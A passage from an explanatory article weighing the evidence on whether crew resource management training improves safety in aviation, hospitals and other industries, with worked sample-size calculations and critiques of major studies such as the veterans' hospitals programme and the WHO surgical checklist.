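The control crews' improvement suggests that ordinary whole-flight practice taught threat management about as well as the special course did. But the crews may also have done better because the last trip was easier or they were more relaxed. The observers were the instructor who ran the simulator and the psychologist who ran the experiment, and the paper does not report blinding them to which crews had taken the course. It also does not report random assignment. The researchers measured the crews only once after training,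 so the study can't show whether the gains lasted.

Helmreich and colleagues reported that audits of ordinary flights had found the desired changes in behaviour where airlines combined CRM classes with LOFT and regular refreshers. The same audits found that many pilots did not follow their training on automation, which taught them to confirm changes to the flight computer with each other and to fly by hand in busy airspace instead of reprogramming.

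### Why accident rates can't settle it

Helmreich and colleagues argued in 1999 that researchers cannot use the accident rate, the most obvious measure, to test whether CRM works. They wrote that because crashes are so rare and courses so varied, strong conclusions about training over any limited period "will never be possible".

A calculation shows how large the problem is. Suppose that one flight in a million crashes without the training, and that the training prevents a fifth of those crashes. A researcher compares two groups of flights, one with trained crews and one without, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The standard formula for the number of flights in each group, *n*, is:

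*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the crash rate without training (0.000001) and *p*₂ the rate with it (0.0000008). The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The first term is 7.84. The bracket comes to 0.0000018, and dividing it by the square of the difference between the rates (0.0000002) gives 45 million. Multiplying that by 7.84 gives about 353 million flights in each group. An airline with a million flights a year would need 353 years to complete one group.

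| Share of crashes prevented | Flights needed in each group | Expected crashes, untrained and trained |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 47 million | 47 and 24 |
| A fifth | 353 million | 353 and 282 |
| A tenth | 1,490 million | 1,490 and 1,341 |

*Author's calculation, using the formula above. The crash rate is an illustration, not a measured figure.*

Incalcaterra and Holt cite a US government report on 169 airline accidents, which found that pilots' performance contributed to about 30 percent of them. Poor use of CRM principles contributed to at least a third of those accidents, or roughly a tenth of the total, so even a perfect course might have prevented little more than that.

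The formula also assumes that the two groups differ only in their training. Airlines that adopted CRM early differed from the others in their routes, aircraft and management too, so real comparisons are less reliable than the formula implies.

### The US Navy's accident record

Military flying has far more accidents than airline flying, so an effect should be easier to see there. The US Navy and Marine Corps introduced CRM in the late 1980s, and every naval aviator has classroom training and an evaluation in flight or in a simulator each year. To evaluate the programme, O'Connor and colleagues examined all 238 tactical jet and helicopter accidents from 1997 to 2007 that the Navy put in its most serious class. Each of these accidents destroyed an aircraft, caused more than a million dollars' damage, or killed or permanently disabled someone.

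They tested whether the accident rate had changed from year to year by more than chance. They calculated how many accidents to expect each year at a constant rate, ran 10,000 random simulations on that assumption, and compared the spread with the real figures. They could not rule out a constant rate for either type of aircraft, whether they counted all the accidents or only those with a CRM failure. They concluded that there was no evidence that the training was affecting the rate.

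The flat rate does not show that the training fails, because every aviator had already received it when the period began and the course barely changed afterwards. If CRM had prevented the same proportion of accidents every year, the rate would have been just as flat. The researchers had no untrained squadrons to compare with, and thought it would be unethical to withhold the training to create a comparison group.

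Chance could also have hidden a real improvement. There were about 98 helicopter accidents in the eleven years, or nine a year, and a total that small typically changes by about three from one year to the next by chance alone. A course that prevented a fifth of the accidents would have lowered the yearly total by about two.

Some of the Navy's figures look worse for CRM. Investigators found a CRM failure in 45 percent of major accidents from 1986 to 1990, 56 percent from 1990 to 1996 and 69 percent from 1997 to 2007. But this share can rise because other causes have become rarer, as with human error in airline accidents, and investigators may have become more likely to identify a CRM failure once the term was widely known. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq also changed the kind of training flights crews made, and many crews were learning to fly new aircraft.

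Two earlier studies of the Navy had different results. One from 1991 reported fewer accidents from aircrew error. The other, from 1999, found no effect, and its researchers thought this was because the Navy had not adapted the course to different kinds of aircraft. The content may also be out of date. Pollitt and colleagues cite a 2019 assessment by O'Connor and others, which found that US military CRM still followed "a model largely unchanged for several decades".

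### What else improved in the same decades

Flying became much safer in the decades after United began its course, but airlines and regulators were changing many other things too.

US regulators had required ground-proximity warning systems on large airliners since the mid-1970s. These sound an alarm when an aircraft is descending dangerously towards the ground, and later versions give the crew more time by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. Airliners also gained equipment that warns of a possible collision with another aircraft, and radar that detects sudden changes of wind near the runway. Engines became so reliable that from the mid-1980s regulators allowed twin-engine airliners to fly long routes over the Atlantic. Better simulators let pilots practise failures too dangerous to rehearse in the air.

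Several of these changes are meant to prevent the same accidents as CRM. If a crew descends too low because the first officer did not challenge the captain, a ground-proximity alarm can still save them. It also gives the first officer a reason to insist on climbing that doesn't depend on rank. If the crew climb away safely, the alarm has helped, but training them to respond to it together may have helped too, and accident rates can't show how much each contributed.

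Only four US airlines had full programmes by 1985, and they would have had too few crashes for a useful comparison with airlines that adopted the training later. Some had also acted because of a recent accident, which would distort the comparison. Suppose an airline averages one crash every five years, has two in one year, and then buys a course. The next few years will probably look better even if the course has no effect, because two crashes in a year was unusually bad luck.

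### United 232

Because there are no usable statistics, supporters of CRM often cite individual flights, above all United Airlines Flight 232. On 19 July 1989 the DC-10 lost its flight controls, and the crew steered it with engine power. The captain, Al Haynes, and his first officer and flight engineer were soon joined by Dennis Fitch, an off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger. Fitch took over the throttles while the others struggled with the controls, talked to the ground and prepared for the landing. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived the crash at Sioux City.

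Haynes credited CRM in a 1991 talk to NASA staff. He said that the four men had 103 years of flying experience between them but had never practised this failure, so he had no reason to think he knew more about it than the other three. He was certain they would not have reached the airport if he had not let everyone contribute. He also credited luck, because the accident happened in daylight and good weather, and members of the Air National Guard were on duty at the airport when the aircraft arrived.

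United had been teaching crews to work this way for eight years, and letting a stranger work the throttles is the sort of behaviour the course was meant to encourage. The NTSB praised the crew highly. It had other DC-10 pilots attempt the same landing in a simulator, and they could not do it reliably. This shows how hard the task was, but not what CRM added, because the Board did not compare trained pilots with untrained ones.

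Haynes's testimony is good evidence of how he understood his own decisions, but he could not know what he would have done without the course. He may always have been a captain who listened, and some of the crews in Ruffell Smith's simulator had coped well before any US airline taught CRM. One success can show that cooperation is possible in an extreme emergency and can help save lives, but not how often training produces it.

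People also tend to credit CRM training for good outcomes and blame bad ones on too little of it. After the crash of Northwest Flight 255, whose pilots had had only brief CRM instruction, investigators asked for more crew training. If cases are judged this way, no accident can count as evidence against the training.

### The case for the training and the case for doubt

Supporters can argue for CRM in steps. Accident reports describe crews who crashed because they did not share or act on information they had. In the simulator, trained crews share more information and plan further ahead, and line audits have found some of the same changes on ordinary flights. Crews who catch more errors should crash less often, unless the training also does some harm, which no review has reported. Airlines accept similar reasoning when they have pilots practise engine failures, since nobody has run a trial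 to prove that this reduces crashes. Idowu, Augustine and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Crew Resource Management (CRM) and Single-Pilot Resource Management (SRM) in Aviation*, concluded that CRM had reduced human error and improved safety, and that the version for pilots who fly alone had done less. They attributed the difference partly to the lack of consistent, monitored human factors training in private flying. But private flying also has simpler aircraft and less experienced pilots, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the course itself works.

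Sceptics can question every step of the evidence. Many of the simulator studies are small, and they often measured crews soon after the course, though airline pilots' attitudes have slipped over several years. People who designed or sold the training ran some of the evaluations. Pilots still report keeping quiet decades after airlines began teaching them to speak up. "CRM" also covers everything from a week of simulator practice to an online slide show, so good results from the best courses don't show that the others work.

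The evidence suggests that well-designed training with simulator practice probably improves how crews work together. It is reasonable to infer that this prevents some accidents, but nobody has measured how many. Any effect of a passive online course on crews' behaviour is an assumption.

Newer research has done little to narrow the gap. Pollitt and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the calls for more rigorous evaluation "seem not to have borne fruit", judging by the lack of recent studies. Research on CRM does continue, and Ra (2025), in *An Integrative Review on the Effectiveness of Crew Resource Management*, found 37 empirical studies from the previous decade on CRM between pilots and cabin crew alone. *Crew Resource Management Evaluation for Pilots*, a recent conference paper, describes proposals to assess pilots with new technology or to replace the present methods with a broader assessment.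 Better scoring would help, but researchers would still need to compare trained and untrained crews.

Airlines could test the training without waiting for crashes by counting unstable approaches, which line audits found on about 5 percent of flights. By the formula used above, detecting a fall from 5 percent to 4 would take about 6,700 flights in each group, compared with 353 million for the same proportional fall in crashes. The number needed would be higher because the same pilots fly many of the flights, but a large airline could still collect enough data from its flight data recorders within months. It could give a redesigned course to randomly chosen pilots first and to the others a year later. The trial would measure the effect on only one known hazard, and researchers would still have to estimate how many accidents the avoided unstable approaches would have caused.

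## How was the training adapted for hospitals and other workplaces?

Hospitals began to copy crew resource management in 1990, eight years before US regulators required airlines to teach it. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body that funds patient safety research, later defended adapting the training for medicine in *Chapter 3. Team Training in High-risk Contexts*. The reviewers accepted that nobody had established an effect on accidents, but they thought it "not unreasonable" to infer that good teamwork could prevent serious medical errors.

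### Gaba's course for anaesthetists

Anaesthetists were the first to adapt the training. Like pilots, they spend long periods watching instruments while little changes, and may then have only minutes to work out what has gone wrong. David Gaba, an anaesthetist at Stanford University and the Veterans Affairs hospital in Palo Alto, designed a simulator course with colleagues called Anesthesia Crisis Resource Management. They ran it twice in autumn 1990, according to Gaba's *Simulator Training in Anesthesia Growing Rapidly* (1995).

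The course covers the medical treatment of each emergency but concentrates on general principles. These are leadership, teamwork, sharing out the work, communication, using all available information and help, and constantly reassessing the patient. Reassessment guards against fixation on one fault, like that of the United 173 crew.

Trainees do most of their work in a mock operating room with real monitors, according to AHRQ's *Chapter 4. Medical Team Training*. The patient is a mannequin with computer-controlled pulse, breathing and heart sounds. One instructor plays the surgeon and another the nurse, while a director in the next room gives them instructions by radio. The trainees take turns treating the patient, coming in as the first person to help, acting as the scrub technician, and watching. Each scenario lasts about 45 minutes, and the group then discusses the videotape with an instructor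 for about 40 minutes. The full course takes three days.

Suppose the mannequin's blood pressure collapses soon after the trainee gives an antibiotic. The surgeon has just mentioned some bleeding, so the trainee gives fluids and waits, but the pressure keeps falling. A trainee who reassesses may suspect a severe allergic reaction, ask the surgeon to stop, send for help and have somebody prepare adrenaline. In the debriefing, the instructor can ask when bleeding stopped seeming like a good explanation and who in the room had noticed the rash.

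Unlike an airline's whole-flight exercise, the Stanford course trained "single-discipline crews to work in teams", as Gaba, Howard and colleagues (2001) put it in *Simulation-Based Training in Anesthesia Crisis Resource Management (ACRM)*. Anaesthetists learned to deal with surgeons and nurses, but no surgeons or nurses took the course. This let one department run the training by itself, but AHRQ's reviewers considered it a weakness because the people who would work together never practised together. They also thought the course neglected routine operations, and noted that a simulator could cost more than $200,000.

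Other centres changed the format as they adopted it. The University of Toronto planned yearly sessions in which a nurse, a surgeon and up to three anaesthetists trained together. A centre in Boston taught 262 doctors in 59 workshops during its first year, mostly trainees and staff from Harvard's hospitals. Many said months later that they had become better at asking for help. In *Simulation based Assessment* (2017), researchers filmed experienced anaesthetists in simulated emergencies and found that those who called for help did better. But about a quarter of participants received low overall ratings, and people with earlier simulator experience did no better than the rest.

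### Surgeons, pilots and questions from juniors

Helmreich's group at the University of Texas gave operating room staff the questionnaires it had used on pilots. Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich (2000), in *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation*, asked whether junior team members should refrain from questioning their seniors' decisions. Only 55 percent of consultant surgeons rejected the idea, compared with 94 percent of intensive care staff and 94 or 97 percent of pilots (the paper's text and summary differ). Seventy percent of the surgeons said they performed effectively at critical times even when tired, compared with 26 percent of pilots.

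The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the professions. The pilots were surveyed over 15 years in which airlines were teaching CRM, so many knew which answer the industry wanted. The researchers also left out pilots from Asia and Latin America because they had surveyed no hospitals there, and Helmreich's other surveys had found Asian pilots among the most accepting of autocratic captains. The medical sample was small, with 851 operating room staff from 12 hospitals in five countries and 182 intensive care staff from one American hospital. The researchers called their results preliminary.

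"Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation" reported that 64 percent of consultant surgeons rated cooperation with consultant surgeons highly, compared with only 28 percent of surgical nurses and 10 percent of trainee anaesthetists. A surgeon who believes the team already communicates well has little reason to ask whether anybody is worried.

In *On error management*, Helmreich (2000) described an operation on an eight-year-old boy's eardrum in which this kind of silence contributed to his death. The anaesthetist did not connect the stethoscope or temperature probe that would have monitored the boy. Nurses saw the anaesthetist nodding in his chair, but "were afraid of a confrontation" and said nothing. When the surgeon later told him that the boy was breathing 60 times a minute, he did nothing. The surgeon continued to operate, and the boy's heart stopped.

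The nurses' fear in this case is on record, whereas investigators in most of the aviation cases had to guess why a junior crew member kept quiet. Teaching the nurses to speak up would have dealt with only part of the problem, because Helmreich found nine successive errors, and the hospital had also ignored earlier reports about the anaesthetist and had no policy for monitoring patients.

### MedTeams in the emergency department

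Dynamics Research Corporation, a defence contractor, turned a course for US Army helicopter crews into one for emergency departments, called MedTeams. The designers worked with doctors and nurses from 12 hospitals and listed 48 observable behaviours under five headings. They avoided skills specific to one team because the people on duty change with every shift.

MedTeams also changed how a department organised its staff. Each shift was split into core teams of 3 to 10 people, each with at least one doctor and one nurse. Members wore matching armbands, badges or coloured scrubs so they could recognise one another. A separate coordinating team assigned new patients and moved staff or equipment to whichever core team needed them.

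Staff spend eight hours in class and four practising, and instructors then coach them at work for about six months. This format is cheaper than Gaba's and trains the whole department, but participants get much less practice in emergencies. The US Air Force based a similar course on its fighter pilots' training after an incident involving poor teamwork and a newborn baby. From 2001 it required staff in high-risk units, such as operating rooms and maternity wards, to take the course.

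### TeamSTEPPS, tool by tool

AHRQ and the US Department of Defense combined this experience in a package for any hospital. They field-tested it in military hospitals and released it in 2006 as TeamSTEPPS (Team Strategies and Tools to Enhance Performance and Patient Safety), according to Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare's *Integrating Teamwork Principles into Healthcare Practice* (2006). It gives staff short routines, most of which have a counterpart in the cockpit.

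- **Briefing.** Before a shift or an operation, the leader tells the team the plan, who will do what, and what might go wrong. This is the captain's briefing with more people in the room.
- **Huddle.** When the plan changes, the team meets for a minute or two to agree on a new one. An emergency department might do this when three ambulances arrive together. A flight crew briefs again for the same reason when a controller changes the approach.
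- **Debriefing.** Afterwards, the team discusses what went well and what to do differently, as crews do after a simulator flight.
- **Structured handover.** Staff give information in a fixed order, usually situation, background, assessment and recommendation.
- **Two challenges.** Anyone who sees a danger should voice it at least twice. If the response is still inadequate, that person goes to a supervisor or someone else in the chain of command.

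Handover matters more in a hospital than in an airliner because patients pass between shifts and departments, while a crew usually stays with its aircraft until it lands. A nurse phoning a surgeon about a patient might say that his blood pressure has dropped to 85, that he had bowel surgery four hours ago, that she thinks he is bleeding, and that she needs the surgeon to come now. If she left out what she thinks is wrong and what she needs, the call would resemble the Air Florida first officer's hints about the ice.

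The rule about two challenges changed more when hospitals adapted it. A first officer whose captain ignores two challenges can take the controls and land the aircraft, but a nurse can't take over an operation. The hospital version therefore ends with a call to someone else, which takes time and requires that person to act.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. A team member reads its 19 items aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and the part of the body, then check for allergies, a difficult airway and the risk of heavy bleeding. Before the cut, they confirm that the patient has had any antibiotics needed. At the end, they count the instruments and check the labels on specimens.

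The designers of the hospital checklist borrowed its form from the cockpit checklist. Both are short, contain steps that can have serious consequences if forgotten, and fit natural pauses in the work. Someone reads out each item and the person responsible answers. In *Safety in Healthcare*, Fuzier, Izard and colleagues (2023), who include an Air France captain, recommend checklists, cross-checking and reading messages back in the operating room.

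CRM is training, but a checklist is a procedure that a hospital can adopt without teaching anyone to challenge a surgeon. Staff can also tick the boxes without checking the items, much as line auditors saw pilots run checklists from memory. The WHO list overlaps with CRM at the second pause, when everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each say what concerns them about the case. This gives nurses a set time to speak, before there is a mistake to point out.

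### Scoring anaesthetists and surgeons

Trainers need more exact criteria than "good communicator" to judge whether staff use these skills. European aviation psychologists had developed NOTECHS, a scheme for rating pilots on cooperation, leadership and management, situation awareness, and decision making. They left out stress and fatigue because an observer can't easily see them. Psychologists and anaesthetists then used NOTECHS to produce Anaesthetists' Non-Technical Skills (ANTS), which *Basic concepts for crew resource management and non-technical skills* (2015) describes along with a version for anaesthetic assistants. Surgeons have a similar scale, NOTSS.

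Raters using the Anaesthetists' Non-Technical Skills (ANTS) system score an anaesthetist's task management, team working, situation awareness and decision making from what they see and hear. For example, an anaesthetist who tells the surgeon that the patient's blood pressure is falling earns a better mark for team working than one who treats it without saying so.

Such scores need to agree between raters and to predict good care. On a checklist for Gaba's course, agreement between trained raters ranged from 0.60 to 0.93, where 0.70 counts as adequate. The evidence that scores predict good care is weaker. *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety*, a review, reports a study by Westli and colleagues (2010) of 27 Norwegian trauma teams in simulated emergencies. The study scored the teams with ANTS and a scale for military air-defence teams, and compared the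 scores with the teams' medical performance. Five of the 26 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. But in one of the five, teams whose members supported one another more carried out fewer of the key steps.

### Where the comparison with a cockpit fails

Helmreich thought operating rooms were more complex than cockpits, partly because patients are less predictable than aircraft. He warned against the "mindless import" of airline programmes and advised each hospital to begin with its own incident reports, surveys and observations. Medical courses accounted for some of these differences better than others.

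Hospital teams are larger than flight crews, and their members change more often, sometimes in the middle of a case. To deal with this, MedTeams gave team members armbands and taught general teamwork skills, and the WHO surgical checklist has team members introduce themselves by name. Armbands and introductions make it easier to know who is on the team, but they don't give strangers the familiarity that helped tired crews in the 1986 simulator study.

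A flight crew has one captain, but in an operating room the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses belong to separate professions with their own seniors. Helmreich's observers watched a patient with a collapsed lung get worse while the surgeon and anaesthetist argued over whether to stop the operation. Training the professions together, as Toronto did, lets them practise settling such disputes but doesn't establish who has the final word. *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation*, a recent review, still describes healthcare as fragmented and hierarchical.

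Patients are already ill when treatment starts. A captain can refuse to take off in a faulty aircraft, but an emergency department has to treat whoever arrives. Gaba's course therefore teaches prepared responses to many kinds of crisis and constant reassessment in case the first diagnosis is wrong.

Airlines test pilots in simulators throughout their careers, and pilots who fail can't fly passengers until they pass. Hospitals had no general equivalent. Stanford required its trainee anaesthetists to take Gaba's course every year, and the Air Force's order covered its own staff, but most senior surgeons had no similar requirement.

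The last difference is that a fatal crash usually kills the pilot too, while a surgeon survives a fatal operation. This may help explain why pilots accept rules that doctors resist, but it can't be the whole explanation. The KLM captain at Tenerife was risking his own life too, and he took off anyway because he thought the runway was clear. No course can give a surgeon a pilot's personal stake. The nearest substitute was lower malpractice premiums, which some insurers offered to anaesthetists who had taken Gaba's course.

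In *Chapter 5. Conclusions and Recommendations*, AHRQ's reviewers concluded that medicine had no theoretical model of how its teams perform, so course designers were borrowing solutions before anyone had worked out what medical teams needed.

### Ships, oil platforms and control rooms

Other industries borrowed the training too. Shipping companies call it bridge resource management, and some teach a version for engine rooms. Nuclear plants, offshore oil companies and air traffic control services have their own courses. *How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit?* (Havinga, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) reviews 42 works on training in these industries published up to the end of 2015. Sidney Dekker, the critic of threat and error management, co-wrote it. The review leaves out railways because researchers had published so little about crew resource management there.

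Almost every publication gave safety as a goal, but they differed on how the training would achieve it. Ten linked CRM to following procedures more closely, nine treated it as separate from procedures, and the other 23 did not specify the relationship. Every offshore course the reviewers could analyse covered stress or fatigue, but neither of the nuclear courses did. Some maritime courses had a separate module on emergencies, and one publication argued that hierarchy works on a ship in normal conditions but should be flatter in an emergency. Airline captains usually argue the opposite, that emergencies need one person in command.

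The reviewers accepted evidence only if researchers had made a comparison, ruled out chance, and used and analysed their measures properly. Six results from three studies met these criteria. Two were positive, one was mixed and three showed no effect.

| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harrington and Kello, nuclear | Attitudes | Improved |
| Kim and Byun, nuclear | Team behaviour in a simulator | Better than an untrained group |
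| Kim and Byun, nuclear | Situation awareness | No effect |
| Kim and Byun, nuclear | Workload | No effect |
| O'Connor and Flin, offshore oil | Attitudes | Two of four improved |
| O'Connor and Flin, offshore oil | Knowledge | No effect |

Even the positive result on behaviour is doubtful, because Kim and Byun's trained operators were more experienced than the untrained ones, and the people who scored them had designed and taught the course. The failures are also inconclusive, because the offshore sample was small and the workers took the final knowledge test just before going home.

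No shipping or air traffic control study met the standard. One shipping company reported large improvements on several measures between 1992 and 1996, after it introduced the training. But it also introduced three other safety initiatives in that period, and accidents were falling across the industry. A European study of air traffic controllers found significant changes on 17 of 38 attitude questions, some in the wrong direction.

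Havinga and colleagues concluded that these industries had no clear evidence linking CRM to safety. Earlier reviewers had asked for standard courses and tests, but Havinga and colleagues wanted researchers to specify what each course should change and then measure it. Ten publications linked the training to following procedures more closely, but none of the evaluations the team found had measured whether trainees did.

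## Does crew training help patients?

Hospitals can judge team training by patient deaths, because deaths after surgery are far more common than airline crashes. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, recorded about 15 to 17 deaths within 30 days for every 1,000 major operations in US veterans' hospitals. If 15 patients in 1,000 die without the training, and training prevents a fifth of those deaths, a study would need about 23,000 operations in each group to detect the difference, using the formula applied earlier to crashes. The figure for crashes was 353 million flights. The veterans' hospitals supplied data on 182,409 operations in three years.

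It can be hard to tell whether crew training reduces deaths, even in a study with many patients. Some surgical patients die of the illness that brought them to hospital, so better teamwork might prevent only a small share of deaths. Hospitals also tend to train a whole ward or operating department at once, so researchers have to compare hospitals, and there are far fewer hospitals than patients.

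### Nine emergency departments

Morey, Simon and colleagues tested MedTeams, the course adapted from US Army helicopter training, at nine teaching and community hospitals (*Error reduction and performance improvement in the emergency department*, 2002). They trained 684 doctors, nurses and technicians. The comparison group, whose departments agreed to wait for the course, had 374 people, according to Brown University Health, a Rhode Island hospital group.

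Observers rated teamwork and recorded clinical errors before the course and again four and eight months after it. The error rate in the trained departments fell from 30.9 percent to 4.4 percent. Teamwork improved more there than in the comparison departments, and staff did not feel the new routines added to their workload.

The 86 percent fall in errors that Morey and colleagues reported is hard to take at face value. They contacted 16 departments and studied the nine that agreed to take part, so the departments selected themselves, as the researchers acknowledged. They also did not randomly assign the nine to train or to wait. A department that starts with a high error rate has more room to improve, and some of the fall may have been a return to normal after an unusually bad period.

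Recognising an error also takes judgement, and an observer who knows that a department has just had the course may see fewer errors. Morey and Simon had helped to write the course manual, so they had an interest in the result. None of the study's seven outcome measures counted deaths or injuries. The study is reasonable evidence that the course changed how staff worked together, but weak evidence of how much patients benefited.

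### Fifteen labour wards

Nielsen, Goldman and colleagues (2007) tested a version of the same course much more rigorously in *Effects of Teamwork Training on Adverse Outcomes and Process of Care*. They randomly assigned seven US hospitals to train their labour ward staff and eight to carry on as before, balancing the groups for hospital size and type. They trained 1,307 people and analysed 28,536 deliveries.

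The main measure was the Adverse Outcome Index, the percentage of deliveries with at least one of a set of bad outcomes. These include the death of the mother or baby, a ruptured uterus, a blood transfusion, an unplanned stay in intensive care and a severe tear during birth.

| | Control hospitals | Trained hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| After the training | 7.2% | 8.3% |

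The trained hospitals did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The index counts a tear as much as a death, so the researchers also calculated a weighted score, in which a mother's death counted for 750 points and a severe tear for 5. That score did not differ significantly between the groups either.

The researchers also timed eleven steps in the care of the mothers, and only one differed significantly. When doctors decided on an immediate caesarean, the trained hospitals made the first cut after an average of 21.2 minutes, compared with 33.3 minutes in the control hospitals. Twelve minutes could matter greatly in an emergency. But if the training had no effect and the eleven measures were independent, there would still be a 43 percent chance of at least one significant result. The gain may also have come from the on-call group of experienced doctors and nurses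 that each trained hospital had set up to respond to obstetric emergencies. A hospital could set up such a group without teaching the rest of the ward teamwork.

Nielsen and colleagues' first and simplest explanation was that the training may not have worked. They also thought they might have tested it too briefly. Staff had a four-hour session, the hospitals had 120 days to train everyone and adopt the new routines, and the researchers then collected results for 150 days. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which coordinated the trial but was not part of the comparison, the index seemed to take 9 to 12 months to fall significantly.

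The trial was also much smaller than 28,536 deliveries suggests. Women who give birth in the same hospital share its staff and routines, so their outcomes tend to be alike, and each extra delivery adds less information than a delivery somewhere else would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of patients by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (*n* − 1) × *ICC*

Here *n* is the average number of patients per hospital, and *ICC*, the intracluster correlation coefficient, measures how alike patients in the same hospital are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ICC in this trial was only 0.015, but the trained hospitals averaged about 1,472 deliveries each after the course, so the design effect was about 23. Their 10,306 deliveries therefore provided roughly as much information as 450 independent deliveries would have.

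The result was therefore compatible with anything from a large benefit to a large harm. Nielsen and colleagues calculated that a future trial would need at least 11 to 13 hospitals in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a 40 percent fall in the index. Their trial is evidence against a dramatic effect from a short course but doesn't rule out a modest one.

### The veterans' hospitals

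The most encouraging large study comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the US government's hospitals for military veterans. From 2006 it introduced team training in its surgical hospitals over about two years. After two months of preparation, each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another over safety risks and to use a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it. Coaches then interviewed each hospital's team by telephone every quarter for a year.

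Neily and colleagues compared 74 hospitals that had started the programme with 34 that had not. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18 percent at the trained hospitals in the year they joined. They fell by 7 percent at the others, a drop that could have been chance. Each additional quarter in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations, and hospitals that held more briefings and debriefings also had fewer deaths.

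The staff's accounts suggest how this might work. During briefings, some teams discovered that the patient was taking drugs that prevent clotting or still needed a heart assessment. Others found that they lacked an implant or a piece of equipment. A surgeon who learns this before the first cut can postpone the operation or send for what is missing.

Still, the VHA did not choose at random which hospitals trained first. Regional directors ranked their preferred dates by how ready their hospitals were, so the early groups may have been better managed or more eager to improve. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the trained hospitals started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations, compared with 15 at the untrained ones, and both groups finished at 14. The trainers had not seen the death rates when they set the order, so they did not pick hospitals because they had just had a bad year.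 But hospitals with more deaths may have had more to gain from any kind of attention.

Neily and colleagues dealt with this by matching hospitals that had been about equally likely to train early, based on their size, complexity, location and previous results. In the unmatched comparison, deaths fell about two and a half times as much at the trained hospitals as at the others. In the matched comparison, they fell about one and a half times as much. Much of the original gap had therefore come from differences between the hospitals.

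Another problem is that the study compared different years for some hospitals. It compared 2006 with 2007 for the untrained hospitals, but for 32 of the 74 trained hospitals, the years before and during the training were 2007 and 2008. If surgery throughout the system became safer in 2008 for another reason, the untrained group's figures would not show it, and some of the improvement would look like an effect of the training.

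Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011) found in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* that complications had also decreased. This makes the fall in deaths more believable, but the second analysis used data from the same study and has the same weaknesses.

### The checklist that worked in eight hospitals

The WHO tested its surgical checklist in eight cities, including Seattle, Toronto, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared patients before and after its introduction and found that the death rate fell by almost half. Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists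 in Ontario, Canada*, used the change as a natural experiment and found no significant reduction in deaths or complications.

| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | 101 Ontario hospitals (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

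Neither study had a control group of hospitals without the checklist. The Ontario study was much larger, but its estimate for deaths ranged from a 20 percent reduction in the odds to a 3 percent increase, so it can't show that the checklist is useless. The small fall in deaths it recorded, if real, meant about 64 deaths avoided in the three months studied. The study does make it very unlikely that the checklist halved deaths in Ontario.

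One explanation for the difference is how well staff carried out the checklist. In the WHO study, a researcher led the project at each hospital, and management had to support it. Each hospital used the checklist in only one to four operating rooms and had a trained, full-time data collector. Even so, staff completed all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked for only 57 percent of patients, up from 34 percent. In Ontario, almost all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 percent of operations. These figures often came from an operating room nurse who recorded whether the team had completed the list, so they don't show whether the surgeon stopped to listen when the nurse raised a concern.

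Requiring the checklist may have made this worse. Urbach and colleagues suggested that staff might use a checklist less carefully when they haven't chosen to adopt it. But hospitals that adopted it before most others, presumably with more enthusiasm, did no better than later adopters.

The lack of team training is another possible reason. Urbach and colleagues noted that the only later studies to match the WHO results had combined the checklist with team training or a wider set of safety measures. The VHA's programme fits this pattern. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals reported using an educational programme or other special effort to introduce the checklist. If training made the difference, its amount or quality must have mattered.

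The Ontario patients were also at lower risk. About 61 percent of the operations were day cases, and fewer than one patient in a hundred died, so a checklist had less harm to prevent. In the WHO study, deaths fell most clearly at the four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1 to 1.0 percent. At the four in richer countries, including one in Toronto, they fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could be chance. But complications fell significantly in both groups, so the Ontario patients' lower risk can't account for the whole difference between the two studies' results.

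The WHO study may also have overestimated the benefit. The percentages work out to roughly 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after it, and such small numbers can exaggerate an effect. Haynes and colleagues checked whether one hospital, a change in the kinds of operation or the presence of an observer could explain the result, and found that none did. They couldn't check whether the hospitals would have improved without the checklist. They also couldn't measure how often teams introduced themselves or held briefings, so the study can't separate the effect of better teamwork from that of more punctual antibiotics.

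### What the reviews conclude

O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, combined 20 studies of CRM-type courses in acute care, such as surgery and emergency medicine. They sorted the results by the same four levels that reviewers use in aviation.

| Level | Average result |
|---|---|
| Reactions | 4.25 out of 5 |
| Knowledge | Large effect (1.05 standard deviations) |
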